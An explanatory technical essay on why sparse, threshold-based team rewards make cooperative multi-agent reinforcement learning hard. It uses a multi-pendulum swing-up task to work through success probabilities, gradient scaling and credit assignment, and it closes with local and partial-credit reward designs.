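# Sparse shared rewards and credit assignment in multi-agent control

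## The multi-pendulum task and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, or agent, acts on a system, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time. If they form a team, the designer often gives them all the same number, the team reward, because it is usually much easier to tell whether a team has done its job than what each member contributed. Learning from that single number is difficult, especially when it is zero nearly all the time.

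A small test task in *Modeling the Interaction between Agents in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem clearly. The task uses several copies of the single pendulum from Gym, a public library of practice problems for learning algorithms. Each pendulum has its own agent, which observes only that pendulum and chooses the torque on it. The rods start in random positions, and the agents have to swing them up and keep them upright. An episode, or one attempt, lasts 200 steps. On every step, all agents receive +5 if all the angles are below 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The paper gives no unit for the 0.2, but in radians, which the Gym task uses, it is about 11.5° either side of upright. The paper uses the task to test its own algorithm, which makes the agents explore in a correlated way.

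A team that held every rod upright for a whole episode would collect 1,000, while an untrained team will usually collect nothing. The +5 is a threshold team reward, meaning the team receives it only when every sub-system meets its threshold. It is also a sparse reward, since it is zero in nearly every situation an untrained agent encounters. The coupling is the number of agents that must succeed together before the team receives any reward, and here it equals the number of pendulums.

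### Why one pendulum is already hard

The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum*, which reproduces the standard model, the angular acceleration of the rod is

15 sin θ + 3u

in radians per second squared, where θ is the angle from upright and u is the torque, which the code limits to between −2 and 2. (The 15 and the 3 come from a gravity of 10 and a rod of unit mass and unit length.) Gravity can therefore accelerate the rod by up to 15 rad/s², when the rod is horizontal, and the motor by no more than 6.

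When the motor pushes at full strength in one direction on a rod hanging at rest, the rod rises to about 49° from the bottom and falls back. If the agent reverses the torque as the rod begins to fall, so that the motor pushes in the direction of motion, the rod swings to about 122° on the other side. After one more reversal, the rod has more than enough energy to reach the top. These figures follow from the equation above and assume perfect timing. Torque against the motion removes energy, so an agent that pushes at random removes much of the energy it adds.

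Then the agent has to stop the rod. The motor can overcome gravity within about 24° of upright, so the agent can hold the rod in the target band, within 11.5° of upright, but only if the rod arrives slowly. The model caps the speed at 8 rad/s and advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. At that speed the rod moves 0.4 radians per step, which is the full width of the band. A rod that swings quickly over the top may therefore meet the threshold for only a single step, which earns the team no reward unless every other rod is also up then.

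Control engineers have traditionally split the job in two, with one hand-designed controller to pump energy into the pendulum, another to balance it, and a rule for switching between them. A learning agent has to discover both parts, and how much help it gets depends on the reward. The standard reward is dense, meaning that it changes with every movement. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the documentation page for the task in Gym's successor library, gives it as

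r = −(θ² + 0.1 × speed² + 0.001 × torque²)

which runs from about −16.27 at worst to 0 for a motionless upright rod with no torque on it. A rod hanging at rest earns −9.87 per step, a rod at rest on the horizontal −2.47, and a rod 0.25 radians from upright −0.06. Every improvement in angle shows up in the number. Under the rule Ma and colleagues chose, all three of those positions earn exactly 0.

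The dense reward can also lead an agent to a poor policy, though the problem is milder. The rod must fall back through the bottom to gain energy, and the angle penalty is greatest there, so an agent that considered only the next few steps would earn more reward by holding the rod slightly to one side.

Sparse versions of the single pendulum also exist, and they vary in difficulty. CSuite's *Pendulum* starts the rod hanging straight down and gives a reward of 1 near upright and 0 elsewhere, so an agent never gets a reward from a lucky start. *dm_control* (2020) documents a control suite in which the agent receives 1 when the rod is within 30° of upright. That target is far wider than 11.5°, but the motor has only a sixth of the strength needed to lift the mass from rest at the horizontal, compared with two fifths in the Gym model. A success rate on "sparse pendulum swing-up" is therefore hard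 to interpret without the threshold, motor limit and starting position.

### What links the agents

Only the reward links the agents in the multi-pendulum task. The pendulums do not touch, so torque on one rod does not move another. Each agent's observation, which in the standard task is the position of its rod's tip and the rod's angular velocity, contains no information about its teammates.

This makes the task an unusual team problem, because the agents don't need to coordinate. The team does as well as it can if every agent swings its own rod up as fast as possible and holds it there. An engineer who only wanted the rods upright would train one agent on one pendulum and copy it. The task is interesting because it rules out that shortcut, so any remaining difficulty must come from the reward.

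In most real team tasks, physics also links the agents. Zeng, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small drones to carry one load on cables. When any drone pulls, it tilts the load and disturbs the others. The drones do not communicate, but each observes the load, whose motion reflects what the others are doing. In flight tests with three drones, the researchers commanded one to drag the load off position, and the other two compensated. A pendulum agent cannot get information about its teammates this way. But Zeng and colleagues rewarded their drones at every step for the load's position and orientation, with further terms for smooth and economical flight, so the drones never went through long stretches of zero reward.

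The opposite arrangement links the agents physically but rewards them separately. Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, mounted a motor-driven pendulum on a tilting board that a second controller uses to steer a marble through a maze. Each controller has its own reward and has no access to the other's. When they switched the pendulum on, the marble controller's success rate fell from 56.0% to 34.8% over the next 69 episodes, then rose to 62.1% over the following 58. An agent can evidently learn to cope with a neighbour's disturbance quite quickly, provided that its own reward still measures its own performance. In the multi-pendulum task, the agents do not disturb each other, but the reward depends on the performance of all of them.

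### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe such tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines a Dec-POMDP by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving between states under each joint action, one shared reward function, a set of observations for each agent, the probabilities of those observations, a number of steps, and a discount factor. For three pendulums, the state is six numbers, an angle and a speed for each rod. "Partially observable" means that no agent observes all six, and "decentralised" means that each agent chooses its torque from its own observations alone.

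A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. Here it is usually a neural network that outputs a torque or a probability distribution over torques. The joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies. In general, a policy should use the agent's whole history of observations, and Amato warns that policies that use only the latest one can be arbitrarily worse. In the pendulum task, the latest observation is enough because it describes the agent's own rod completely, and earlier observations reveal nothing about the other rods.

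The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is the discount factor. Ma and colleagues used γ = 0.95, so a +5 reward that arrives one second (20 steps) later counts as about 1.8, and one that arrives five seconds later counts as about 0.03. Training aims to find policies with the highest expected return.

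A policy gradient method works on the policy's parameters directly. The agent tries actions, the algorithm records the return that followed each one, and it then shifts the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. In the form that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give, the gradient for agent i is the expected value of

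Q(s, a) × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after the team takes joint action a in state s, and πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses its own action aᵢ given its history τᵢ. The second factor points in the direction that makes aᵢ more likely, and the first says how far to go. It is worth noticing that Q belongs to the whole team while the second factor belongs to one agent. Much of the trouble with team rewards is already visible in that product.

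Since Q is not known in advance, many methods learn an estimate of future reward, called the critic, alongside the policies. Returns also vary widely for reasons unrelated to the action, so the algorithm commonly subtracts the return expected from that state. The difference is the advantage. If the critic predicts 60 from the present state and the chosen torque leads to an outcome worth 65, the advantage is +5 and that torque becomes more likely. A return of 55 would give an advantage of −5 and make the torque less likely, even though the return is positive. Subtracting this expected return makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

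In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm may use all agents' information, but each finished policy runs only on its own agent's observations. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use any information the simulator can supply because it is not needed after training. A critic for the multi-pendulum task can therefore take in every angle and speed. Zeng and colleagues gave their critic the state of the load and of every drone during 17 hours of simulated training on one consumer graphics card, then discarded the critic before the real drones took off.

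### Three difficulties that look alike

When a team fails on the multi-pendulum task, its reward curve stays flat at or near zero, which does not show why the team failed. At least three different problems can cause this, and people often group them together as "sparse reward" or "credit assignment".

**Finding any reward.** Suppose three untrained agents apply random torques for 200 steps and the rods are never all upright at the same moment. Every return is zero, so there is no credit to assign, and the policy gradient estimated from that episode is also zero unless a critic's errors add noise to it. A similar problem can arise even with a single pendulum and a carefully graded reward. Truong and colleagues found that an untrained policy on a board tilting at full range "rarely reaches upright and provides little learning signal", so they had to begin with easier conditions.

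A reward can be sparse because few actions earn it or because it arrives late. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated these two causes in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Their learner outputs a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions in which the learner had to be right, but did not grow with the number of time steps. This happens because the average update shrinks in proportion to the chance of hitting the target, which falls exponentially as the error grows. Late reward only added a phase in which a learner that could already reach the target refined its route.

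Each extra pendulum resembles an extra dimension, since it adds one more angle that must be right at the same instant. The likeness is not exact, because Vastola and Rajan model a single learner that commits to its movements in advance, and they average over so many episodes that sampling noise vanishes. A real team has a limited number of episodes, so it may see no reward where their equations give a very small but usable one.

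Now suppose that the rods do all come up, at step 140. An agent's torque at step 139 hardly mattered, but its torque at step 100 reversed the swing at the right time and made the ascent possible. **Credit assignment over time** is the problem of telling such actions apart. Discounting is a crude solution. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that it gives actions close to the reward a stronger learning signal than distant ones, whether or not they contributed to the outcome. A small back-and-forth swing of the Gym pendulum takes about 1.6 seconds, or 32 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a push made one such swing before the reward receives about a fifth of the credit that the final torque receives.

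Vastola and Rajan may underestimate how much late rewards hinder learning in the pendulum task, because controlling a pendulum is mostly a matter of timing. In their model, where the learner ends up depends only on the sum of the velocities, so it doesn't matter which velocity came at which step.

**Credit assignment** across agents is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward. Suppose two of three agents have learned to hold their rods upright, but the third has not. The reward is 0, the same as if all three rods were hanging down, so the two competent agents get no sign that they are doing well. If the third rod then happens to swing through the top, all three agents receive +5. The algorithm reinforces whatever each agent was doing at the time, including a torque that was about to tip over one of the upright rods. The shared reward alone is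 not enough to determine each agent's contribution. Du and colleagues add that agents struggle to distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

A known problem with shared rewards is the lazy agent, which stops contributing because its effort makes no visible difference to the team reward. In many team tasks, such an agent still receives reward from its teammates' work. But when every pendulum must meet a threshold, one idle rod keeps the team reward at zero. Its teammates' good behaviour then goes unrewarded and may well deteriorate.

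Methods for one of these problems do not automatically help with the others. *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single agents, between exploration methods, which help to discover rewarding trajectories, and methods that work out which earlier decisions led to a delayed outcome. An engineer can separate the problems by altering the pendulum task so that only some of them remain. A single pendulum with the sparse reward keeps the search and timing problems but has no teammates. Three pendulums that share the sum of their dense rewards get plenty of signal from the first step, but the agents must still work out whose actions earned it. If all three rods start upright and at rest, the agents receive the +5 at once, but when it stops, they cannot tell from the reward which rod has fallen.

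## Estimating how rare the reward is and how little it teaches

Before running any episodes, an engineer can estimate how often an untrained team will receive a threshold reward. This short calculation often shows that plain trial and error is unlikely to work. A slightly longer one shows how much each agent can learn from the rewards the team does receive.

### The chance that every rod is up at once

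The target band covers 0.4 of the 6.28 radians in a full circle, so a rod at a uniformly random angle is inside it 6.4% of the time. The joint success probability is the chance that all the rods are in the band at once. If their angles are independent, this probability equals 0.064 raised to the power of the number of rods. The table also gives the chance that at least one rod is up, which matters under a different reward rule described below.

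| Pendulums | All upright | At least one upright |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 0.41% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.026% | 18% |
| 5 | about 1 in a million | 28% |
| 10 | about 1 in 900 billion | 48% |

An episode lasts 200 steps, so two untrained agents should average about 0.8 rewarded steps per episode. Three should average 0.05, or one rewarded step in about 20 episodes, and five should average one in about 4,800 episodes. Ma and colleagues had this problem when they enlarged their team of agents. They described the rewards as "extremely sparse" and added small rewards for partial success.

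The 6.4% estimate assumes that the rod's angle is uniformly distributed. This is true at the first step, since the standard task starts the rod at a random angle anywhere in the circle, with a speed of at most 1 rad/s, according to the Farama Foundation. At later steps the estimate is too high, because a rod that starts low and moving slowly tends to stay low under random pushes.

The random start also produces lucky rewards. Three rods all begin inside the band in about one episode in 3,900, and the agents then collect +5 before any of them has done anything useful. Such an episode can teach them something about balancing, but nothing about swinging up. An engineer who sees a few rewards early in training should check whether they came in the first steps of an episode.

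Successive steps are not independent either. A rod at rest 0.1 radians from upright, with no torque on it, takes about a third of a second, or six or seven steps, to fall out of the band. Rewarded steps therefore come in runs. If a run lasts five steps on average, the 0.05 rewarded steps per episode come from about one episode in 100. The average reward is the same as it would be with independent steps, but the team has to wait five times as long to see any.

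It is fair to assume the rods are independent as long as the agents choose their torques separately. If the rods' movements were correlated, they would all be up at once much more often. Three rods that always moved together would all be up 6.4% of the time, about 250 times as often as three independent rods.

Batch size matters too, because a batch with no successes gives the algorithm nothing to compare. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the chance of such a batch as (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and K is the number of attempts. With p = 0.1 and K = 16, that chance is 18.5%. If one three-pendulum episode in 100 contains a reward, 85% of 16-episode batches contain none. With five pendulums and the same run length, more than 99.9% of batches contain none.

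### Team size and coupling

In the multi-pendulum task, every added agent must also succeed, but in many team tasks the number of agents that must succeed is separate from the size of the team. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a standard test in which simulated rovers look for points of interest. A point counts only if enough rovers observe it at once, and the experimenter sets this required number, called the coupling, separately from team size.

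Having more agents than a task requires makes the reward less rare. If each rover independently has a 6.4% chance of being in the right place and a point needs three rovers, a team of three succeeds 0.026% of the time. A team of six succeeds 0.45% of the time, about 17 times as often, because any three of its rovers will do. An engineer estimating the sparsity of a new task therefore needs to know the coupling (how many agents the reward requires) as well as the number of agents.

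At a coupling of one, a larger team finds rewards more easily. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small language models that could send each other messages. The whole team received

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent reached the correct answer and 0 otherwise. (Tokens are the pieces of text a language model produces, so the second factor is a charge for effort.) In one task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could reach alone. If each agent succeeds independently with probability p, the team succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with every agent added. At the pendulum's 6.4%, a team of five would succeed 28% of the time instead of once in a million.

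Rewarding the team when any one agent succeeded made the reward easy to find only when one agent could do the job without the others. The researchers used the same reward in a second task, where each agent held a private number and at least one agent had to submit the complete sorted list. In a team of N, that agent needed N − 1 successful transfers of information. If each transfer works with probability q, the team's chance of success is at most N × q^(N−1). At q = 0.5, this limit is 50% for four agents, 6% for eight and 0.05% for sixteen. Training made the transfers reliable enough for teams of four to succeed 93% of the time, but teams of sixteen still struggled.

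### Why the learning curve is flat and then steep

Joint success also determines how strongly each agent learns. Let pᵢ be the probability that rod i is upright at a given step. Since the rods do not affect one another, the team's expected reward at that step is 5 × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N. Agent i can change only pᵢ, so its gradient is

5 × (product of its teammates' probabilities) × ∇pᵢ

The expression for an agent training alone is the same but without the product, so teammates' probabilities scale down an agent's average update. With two untrained teammates, the product is 0.064 × 0.064 = 0.004, and the average update is about 250 times smaller than it would be for a single pendulum. If both teammates hold their rods up 90% of the time, the product is 0.81, and the agent's average update is about 200 times larger than with untrained teammates, even though its own skill is the same.

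When one success is enough, the scaling factor is the product of the teammates' probabilities of failing, because an agent's success changes the outcome only if everyone else has failed. The factor starts near 1 and shrinks as the team improves. With two teammates that each succeed 90% of the time, it is 0.01. An any-success reward therefore slows learning once teammates are good, whereas a threshold reward slows it while they are bad.

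A small model shows what the product does to a learning curve. Suppose each agent has one adjustable number x and succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). All agents start equal and follow the exact gradient. Then p grows at a rate proportional to

p^(N+1) × (1 − p)²

Starting from 6.4%, three agents take about 48 times as long as one agent to reach 90%, and five agents take about 6,800 times as long.

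Nearly all of that time passes while joint success is close to zero. The team of three spends 83% of it raising p from 6.4% to 12.7%, which raises joint success from 0.026% to 0.2%, a change too small to see on a plot of team reward. The final rise in p from 50% to 90%, which lifts joint success from 12.5% to 73%, takes 1.5% of the time. The fraction of steps that each rod spends upright is a much better early sign of progress, because it doubles while the reward curve still looks flat.

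The model understates the difficulty of learning because its agents know the exact gradient. A real team has to estimate the gradient from episodes that nearly all return zero, so its policies may drift for a long time before any episode moves them toward the reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows the same problem in single language models, where rare successes require large batches and can produce an early plateau.

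Pass-or-fail rewards also give single learners a curve of this shape. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes such a reward as flat at the bottom, flat at the top and vertical in between. In its hardest run on mathematics problems, 70% of training steps had a gradient of exactly zero. The training method learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them succeed or all of them fail. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the learner has mastered the task or that it has never succeeded. In the pendulum task, an engineer who knows the maximum is 1,000 can tell which from the height of the curve.

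Joint success also falls steeply when each agent gets slightly worse. If five agents slip from 90% to 80% each, joint success falls from 59% to 33%. The factor that scales each agent's gradient falls from 0.66 to 0.41, so the signal that would correct the slip weakens as the slip grows. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) reports such a decline in a repeated auction, where a bid just below the winning price earns nothing. The learners improved substantially, then slid into nearly zero reward as they sampled winning bids less and less often. In one collapse that the paper examines closely, the critic's errors had made the wrong side of the threshold look better. The paper studied auctions, so how often pendulum teams collapse in this way is unknown, but the conditions for it are all present.

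### One useful sample in 2^N

The product formula describes the average update, but training uses a limited number of samples, and a small average can be hard to detect among them. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) quantifies this difficulty in an example without states or time steps. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 once. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, and every θᵢ starts at 0.5. The team receives a reward of 1 if all agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise.

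The policy gradient estimate from one sample is the reward multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's choice. At θᵢ = 0.5 that derivative is +2 for choosing 1 and −2 for choosing 0. But the reward is zero unless everyone chose 1, so each agent's estimate takes only two values:

- 2, with probability 1/2^N
- 0, with probability 1 − 1/2^N

Its mean is 2/2^N, which is the true gradient. Its variance is 4 × (1/2^N − 1/4^N). Dividing the mean by the square root of the variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

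1/√(2^N − 1)

The paper's proof drops the factor of 2 from the estimate, but that factor cancels in this ratio. The ratio is 1 for one agent, 0.38 for three, 0.18 for five and 0.03 for ten. Averaging m samples multiplies the ratio by √m, so a team of N agents needs 2^N − 1 samples to bring it back to 1. That is 7 samples for three agents, 1,023 for ten and about a million for twenty.

Lowe and colleagues express the result as the probability that a one-sample step goes in the right direction, which is 1/2^N. On all other samples the estimate is exactly zero, so the agents take no step rather than a wrong one. Wrong steps appear once the algorithm subtracts an imperfect critic's prediction, because each zero-reward sample then pushes the agents slightly towards or away from the actions they took.

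The published proposition rewards any unanimous choice, whether all zeros or all ones, but its proof uses only the all-ones reward. If both conventions are rewarded, the expected reward is the product of the θᵢ plus the product of the (1 − θᵢ). When every θᵢ is 0.5, raising any one of them increases the first product exactly as much as it decreases the second, so the true gradient is zero and no step can point in its direction. The agents would first have to drift by chance towards one convention. The pendulum task resembles the version in the proof, because each rod has a single target and no agent has to guess which target its teammates prefer.

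Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial", and it understates the difficulty of the pendulum task. If each agent starts with a 6.4% chance of success, the same derivation gives 15.7^N instead of 2^N. Three agents then need about 3,900 independent samples for a ratio of 1. Even that figure assumes each agent makes only one choice per sample, whereas swinging a rod up takes dozens of well-timed torques.

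Lowe and colleagues point out that the variance of the gradient falls in this example as the number of agents grows. But the signal falls faster, and the difficulty depends on the ratio between the two. Researchers often summarise this difficulty by saying that the variance grows with the number of agents, which is not true here.

Variance does grow when many agents' efforts add up to one reward. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximate the variance of one agent's gradient as

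σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) × σ²(other agents)

so the batch has to grow in proportion to the team. This is a far milder problem. Ten times as many agents need roughly ten times as much data, while under a threshold reward ten *more* agents need about a thousand times as much, even in the kind version of the example.

Noise from teammates' exploration may hardly matter in small teams. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with less noisy signals specific to each agent in teams of language models. With three agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as one of these signals, and training with that signal brought no improvement. With nine agents, a different individual signal had about a tenth of the shared reward's noise, and agents trained on it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. So if a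 team of three pendulums fails, the rarity of the reward is a more likely cause than noise from teammates' exploration.

### Average, local and threshold rewards

These results all concern the policy gradient, and other algorithms might do better. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm that learns from a shared average. Their worst case is again a one-step problem. Each of n agents has two actions, and the right one earns 1 while the other earns 0. The algorithm sees only the average reward over all agents and must find the right action for each.

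The proof works by counting the reward sequences that the algorithm could observe. With n agents, the average reward can take only n + 1 values, from 0/n to n/n, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m sequences. For any deterministic algorithm, the sequence determines the final policy, so the algorithm can produce at most (n + 1)^m policies.

Now choose the right actions by tossing a coin for each agent. Any fixed policy will be right for about half the agents, and the chance that it is right for 90% or more is at most e^(−0.32n). The chance that *any* of the algorithm's possible policies does so well is at most the number of policies times that figure. For this to reach even one quarter, the number of trials must satisfy

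m ≥ (0.32n + log ¼) / log(n + 1)

which grows almost in proportion to n. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to algorithms that do make random choices.

The formula requires only 7 trials for 100 agents and 47 for 1,000. Bagnell and Ng suggest that 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, but that figure ignores the bound's constant and logarithm, which bring it down to about 2,800. However, a simple method that changes one agent's action at a time and checks whether the average goes up or down does need n + 1 trials for n agents.

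If each agent can see its own reward, a single trial is enough in this problem, because every agent that earned 0 switches. Bagnell and Ng prove more generally that when agents influence only a few neighbours and rewards are local, the number of trials needs to grow only with log n. Every trial tests all the agents at once. A larger team needs more trials only because noise is more likely to mislead at least one agent, and the chance of misleading any particular agent falls exponentially with the number of trials.

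The experiments agree with the theory. The first used a team of 400 agents according to the text, but 200 according to one of the plots. The right action earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the wrong action earned it with probability 0.2. An algorithm that observed local rewards learned much faster than one that had to infer them from the average. In the second experiment, agents rebooted failing computers in a network where one failure makes neighbouring failures more likely. With the global reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With local rewards, it stayed about the same as the network grew to more than 100 agents, but the agents were not guaranteed to settle on what was best for the whole network.

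The logarithmic result assumes that some exploration policy already visits every relevant local situation often enough. This condition matters a great deal when rewards are sparse. Bagnell and Ng acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and they make it to separate exploration from the question of how much data the learner needs. For a pendulum, it would mean that somebody had already found a way to get the rod to the top regularly.

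With a threshold in place of the average, the team receives 1 only if every agent is right. There are 2^n combinations of actions, and a reward of 0 rules out only the combination tried. A central controller that never repeats a combination finds the right one after about 2^(n−1) trials on average. Agents that guess independently repeat combinations and take about twice as long. For 20 agents, finding the answer takes at most 21 trials with the average reward, one with local rewards, and about half a million with the threshold reward. The agents, their actions and the correct answer are the same in all three cases.

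No learning algorithm can avoid this search without further information, because the rewards before the first success are all the same. Real tasks sometimes provide such information. For example, a rod's speed and angle show whether it is close to the top, even though the reward does not.

Averaging rewards across a team can hinder learning when the team is large. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, studied agents that split their rewards equally. In their example, one agent must visit a place to unlock a reward that it or another agent can collect elsewhere. A lone agent gets nothing for the visit itself, but an agent with teammates can receive a share immediately if one of them is already at the other place. A bigger team makes this more likely, but it also makes each agent's reward depend less on its own actions, so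 beyond some size learning gets worse. Under a threshold reward, adding teammates who must also succeed weakens the link between each agent's actions and its reward in the same way, and also makes rewards rarer.

### Lazy agents and the cost of effort

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained one central controller for two agents and found that it sometimes left one idle. One agent had learned something useful first, and the other became idle because its exploration interfered with the first agent and lowered the team reward. They compare this to a two-player football team in which the weaker player's shots usually miss, so that player learns not to shoot.

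That explanation requires a teammate who can earn the reward alone. It fits an any-success rule, where an agent's own contribution matters less as its teammates improve. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes agents that contribute little and rely on others as a persistent problem in language-model teams, and notes that older multi-agent systems had it too. In the pendulum task, no agent can rely on a teammate this way.

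A threshold reward can still produce lazy agents if designers also penalize effort, as they often do, for example to save energy or protect a motor. With three pendulums and untrained agents, the expected team reward is 5 × 0.00026, or about 0.001 per step. If one agent learns to hold its rod up all the time, its teammates' rods are still up together only 0.4% of the time, so the expected reward rises to 5 × 0.004, or 0.02 per step. If the average penalty for swinging up and balancing is larger than this gain of about 0.02 per step, the agent does better by letting its rod hang.

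The same effort would be well worthwhile in a good team. If both teammates were up 90% of the time, mastery would add about 3.8 per step. With an effort penalty of 0.1, working is worthwhile only when each teammate is up at least about 15% of the time. Such a team can therefore settle into everyone working or nobody working, and an untrained team starts below the 15% threshold.

Even an effort penalty well below 0.02 can do harm, because an agent learns from small changes in its behaviour, not by comparing doing nothing with mastering the task. Doubling the time its rod spends upright, from 6.4% to 12.7%, gains it only about 0.001 per step. The torque penalty in the standard dense reward is at most 0.004 per step and averages about 0.0013 for torques spread evenly over the motor's range. It is negligible next to the angle penalty it normally accompanies, but if added to the sparse team reward,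 it would be about as large as the entire reward an untrained team of three can expect. The agents would also incur it on every step, so they might well learn to switch off their motors before learning anything else. Ma and colleagues describe no effort penalty in their task, so their agents had no such reason to switch off their motors, although the sparse reward gave them very little reason to keep using them.

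Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by penalizing effort only when the team succeeded. A failing team in their system receives 0 however many tokens it uses, so it gains nothing by quitting early. Since the penalty never exceeds a quarter of the reward, any success is worth more than any failure. A designer could do the same with the pendulums by subtracting the torque penalty only on steps when all the rods are up. The agents could then pump energy into their rods without penalty and would lose reward only for wasting torque while balancing.

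Giving each agent its own reward does not always stop it from being lazy. When Jha and colleagues rewarded agents individually in the number-sharing task, each agent gained from reading its teammates' numbers but not from sending its own. More and more agents waited for the others to go first, and many eventually stopped sending altogether. The success rate reached only 13%, compared with 93% with the team reward. Individual rewards would suit the pendulum agents well because they have nothing to share, but in a task where agents depend on each other's help, individual rewards could remove the reason to give it.

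## Changing the reward or the order of training tasks

Before choosing a more elaborate learning algorithm, an engineer should check whether the reward has to be so rare. In the pendulum task it doesn't, because each rod's angle is measurable and no rod moves another. The designer can therefore reward each agent for its own rod and ignore the team reward during training. By the uniform-angle estimate, an untrained agent would receive a reward on about 13 of the 200 steps in an episode if the +5 rule applied to its rod alone, compared with 0.05 steps for a team of three. The designer could also give each agent the standard dense reward for its own rod.

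Since the pendulums are identical, copying one trained agent's policy to the others requires even less training. But each copy has to be more reliable than a lone controller would. If each keeps its rod upright on 95% of steps after the swing-up, three rods are all upright on 86% of steps and ten rods on 60%. Ten copies reach 90% only if each keeps its rod upright on about 99% of steps.

Local rewards can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose a cautious policy always holds its rod up for 140 of the 200 steps. A faster policy holds it up for 160 steps in nine episodes out of ten, but for none in the tenth. The faster policy averages 144 steps, so training each agent on its own reward will favour it. In a team of three, however, the fast policies all succeed in only 73% of episodes, so the team averages 117 shared steps, compared with 140 for the cautious team. A final phase of training on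 the team reward can correct this, because by then the reward is no longer rare.

### When local rewards fail

A purely local reward ignores an agent's effects on its neighbours. On the tilting board that Truong and colleagues built, the pendulum's controller loses no reward when the pendulum's swinging makes the marble controller fail. Other tasks have no local measure of success. The drones that Zeng and colleagues trained carry a single load, and measuring one drone alone doesn't show whether the load is in the right place.

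Local goals can also be easy to measure and still conflict with the team's goal. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar et al., 2019) gives an example from the rover task introduced earlier. A team of two rovers must observe two points of interest. The first rover has enough fuel to reach either point, but the second can reach only the one closer to the first rover. If each rover's reward is the negative of its distance to the nearest point, both go to the same point and the team fails. To succeed, the first rover would have to make the longer trip to the other point.

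Adding up all the local rewards trains every agent to help the whole team, but it brings back the noise from teammates' rewards. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) propose a method between this and using each agent's own reward alone. They keep the rewards separate and build a graph of which agents can influence which others at each step. When the algorithm updates an agent, it counts that agent's own rewards from the present step onwards. It counts a teammate's rewards only from the earliest step at which the agent's action could have affected that teammate, directly or through others.

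The method becomes ordinary training on local rewards if no agent can influence another, as with the pendulums, and training on the summed rewards if every agent influences every other at once. Le and Ta prove that their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with the square of the team size when the agents are independent, while the bound for the ordinary gradient on summed rewards grows with the cube.

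The graph is usually unknown, so Le and Ta also learn one. A model predicts one agent's action with and without information about how another agent's state changed. If the extra information cuts the model's uncertainty by more than a tenth, the algorithm links the two agents. On a foraging benchmark, one standard algorithm scored 0.89 with the learned graph, compared with 0.66 for local rewards and 0.68 for summed rewards. A second algorithm scored 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.77. The learned graph brought no improvement on SMAClite, a simplified combat game. Le and Ta note that their procedure assumes an agent can tell from its own state which agents can influence it, and that it may miss influence that comes more through other agents' states than through their actions.

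The method depends on informative local rewards. If the only reward is the shared +5, every action can immediately affect every agent's reward, so the graph is fully connected. The method also doesn't make the shared reward any more frequent.

### Partial credit

When the team reward must be kept, the designer can still reward partial success, as Ma and colleagues did in their larger pendulum teams. For example, a team of three might receive 1 for each upright rod, or 5 in total when all three are upright. An untrained team would then receive a nonzero reward on about 18% of steps, and an agent that improved would raise the team's reward even if its teammates were failing.

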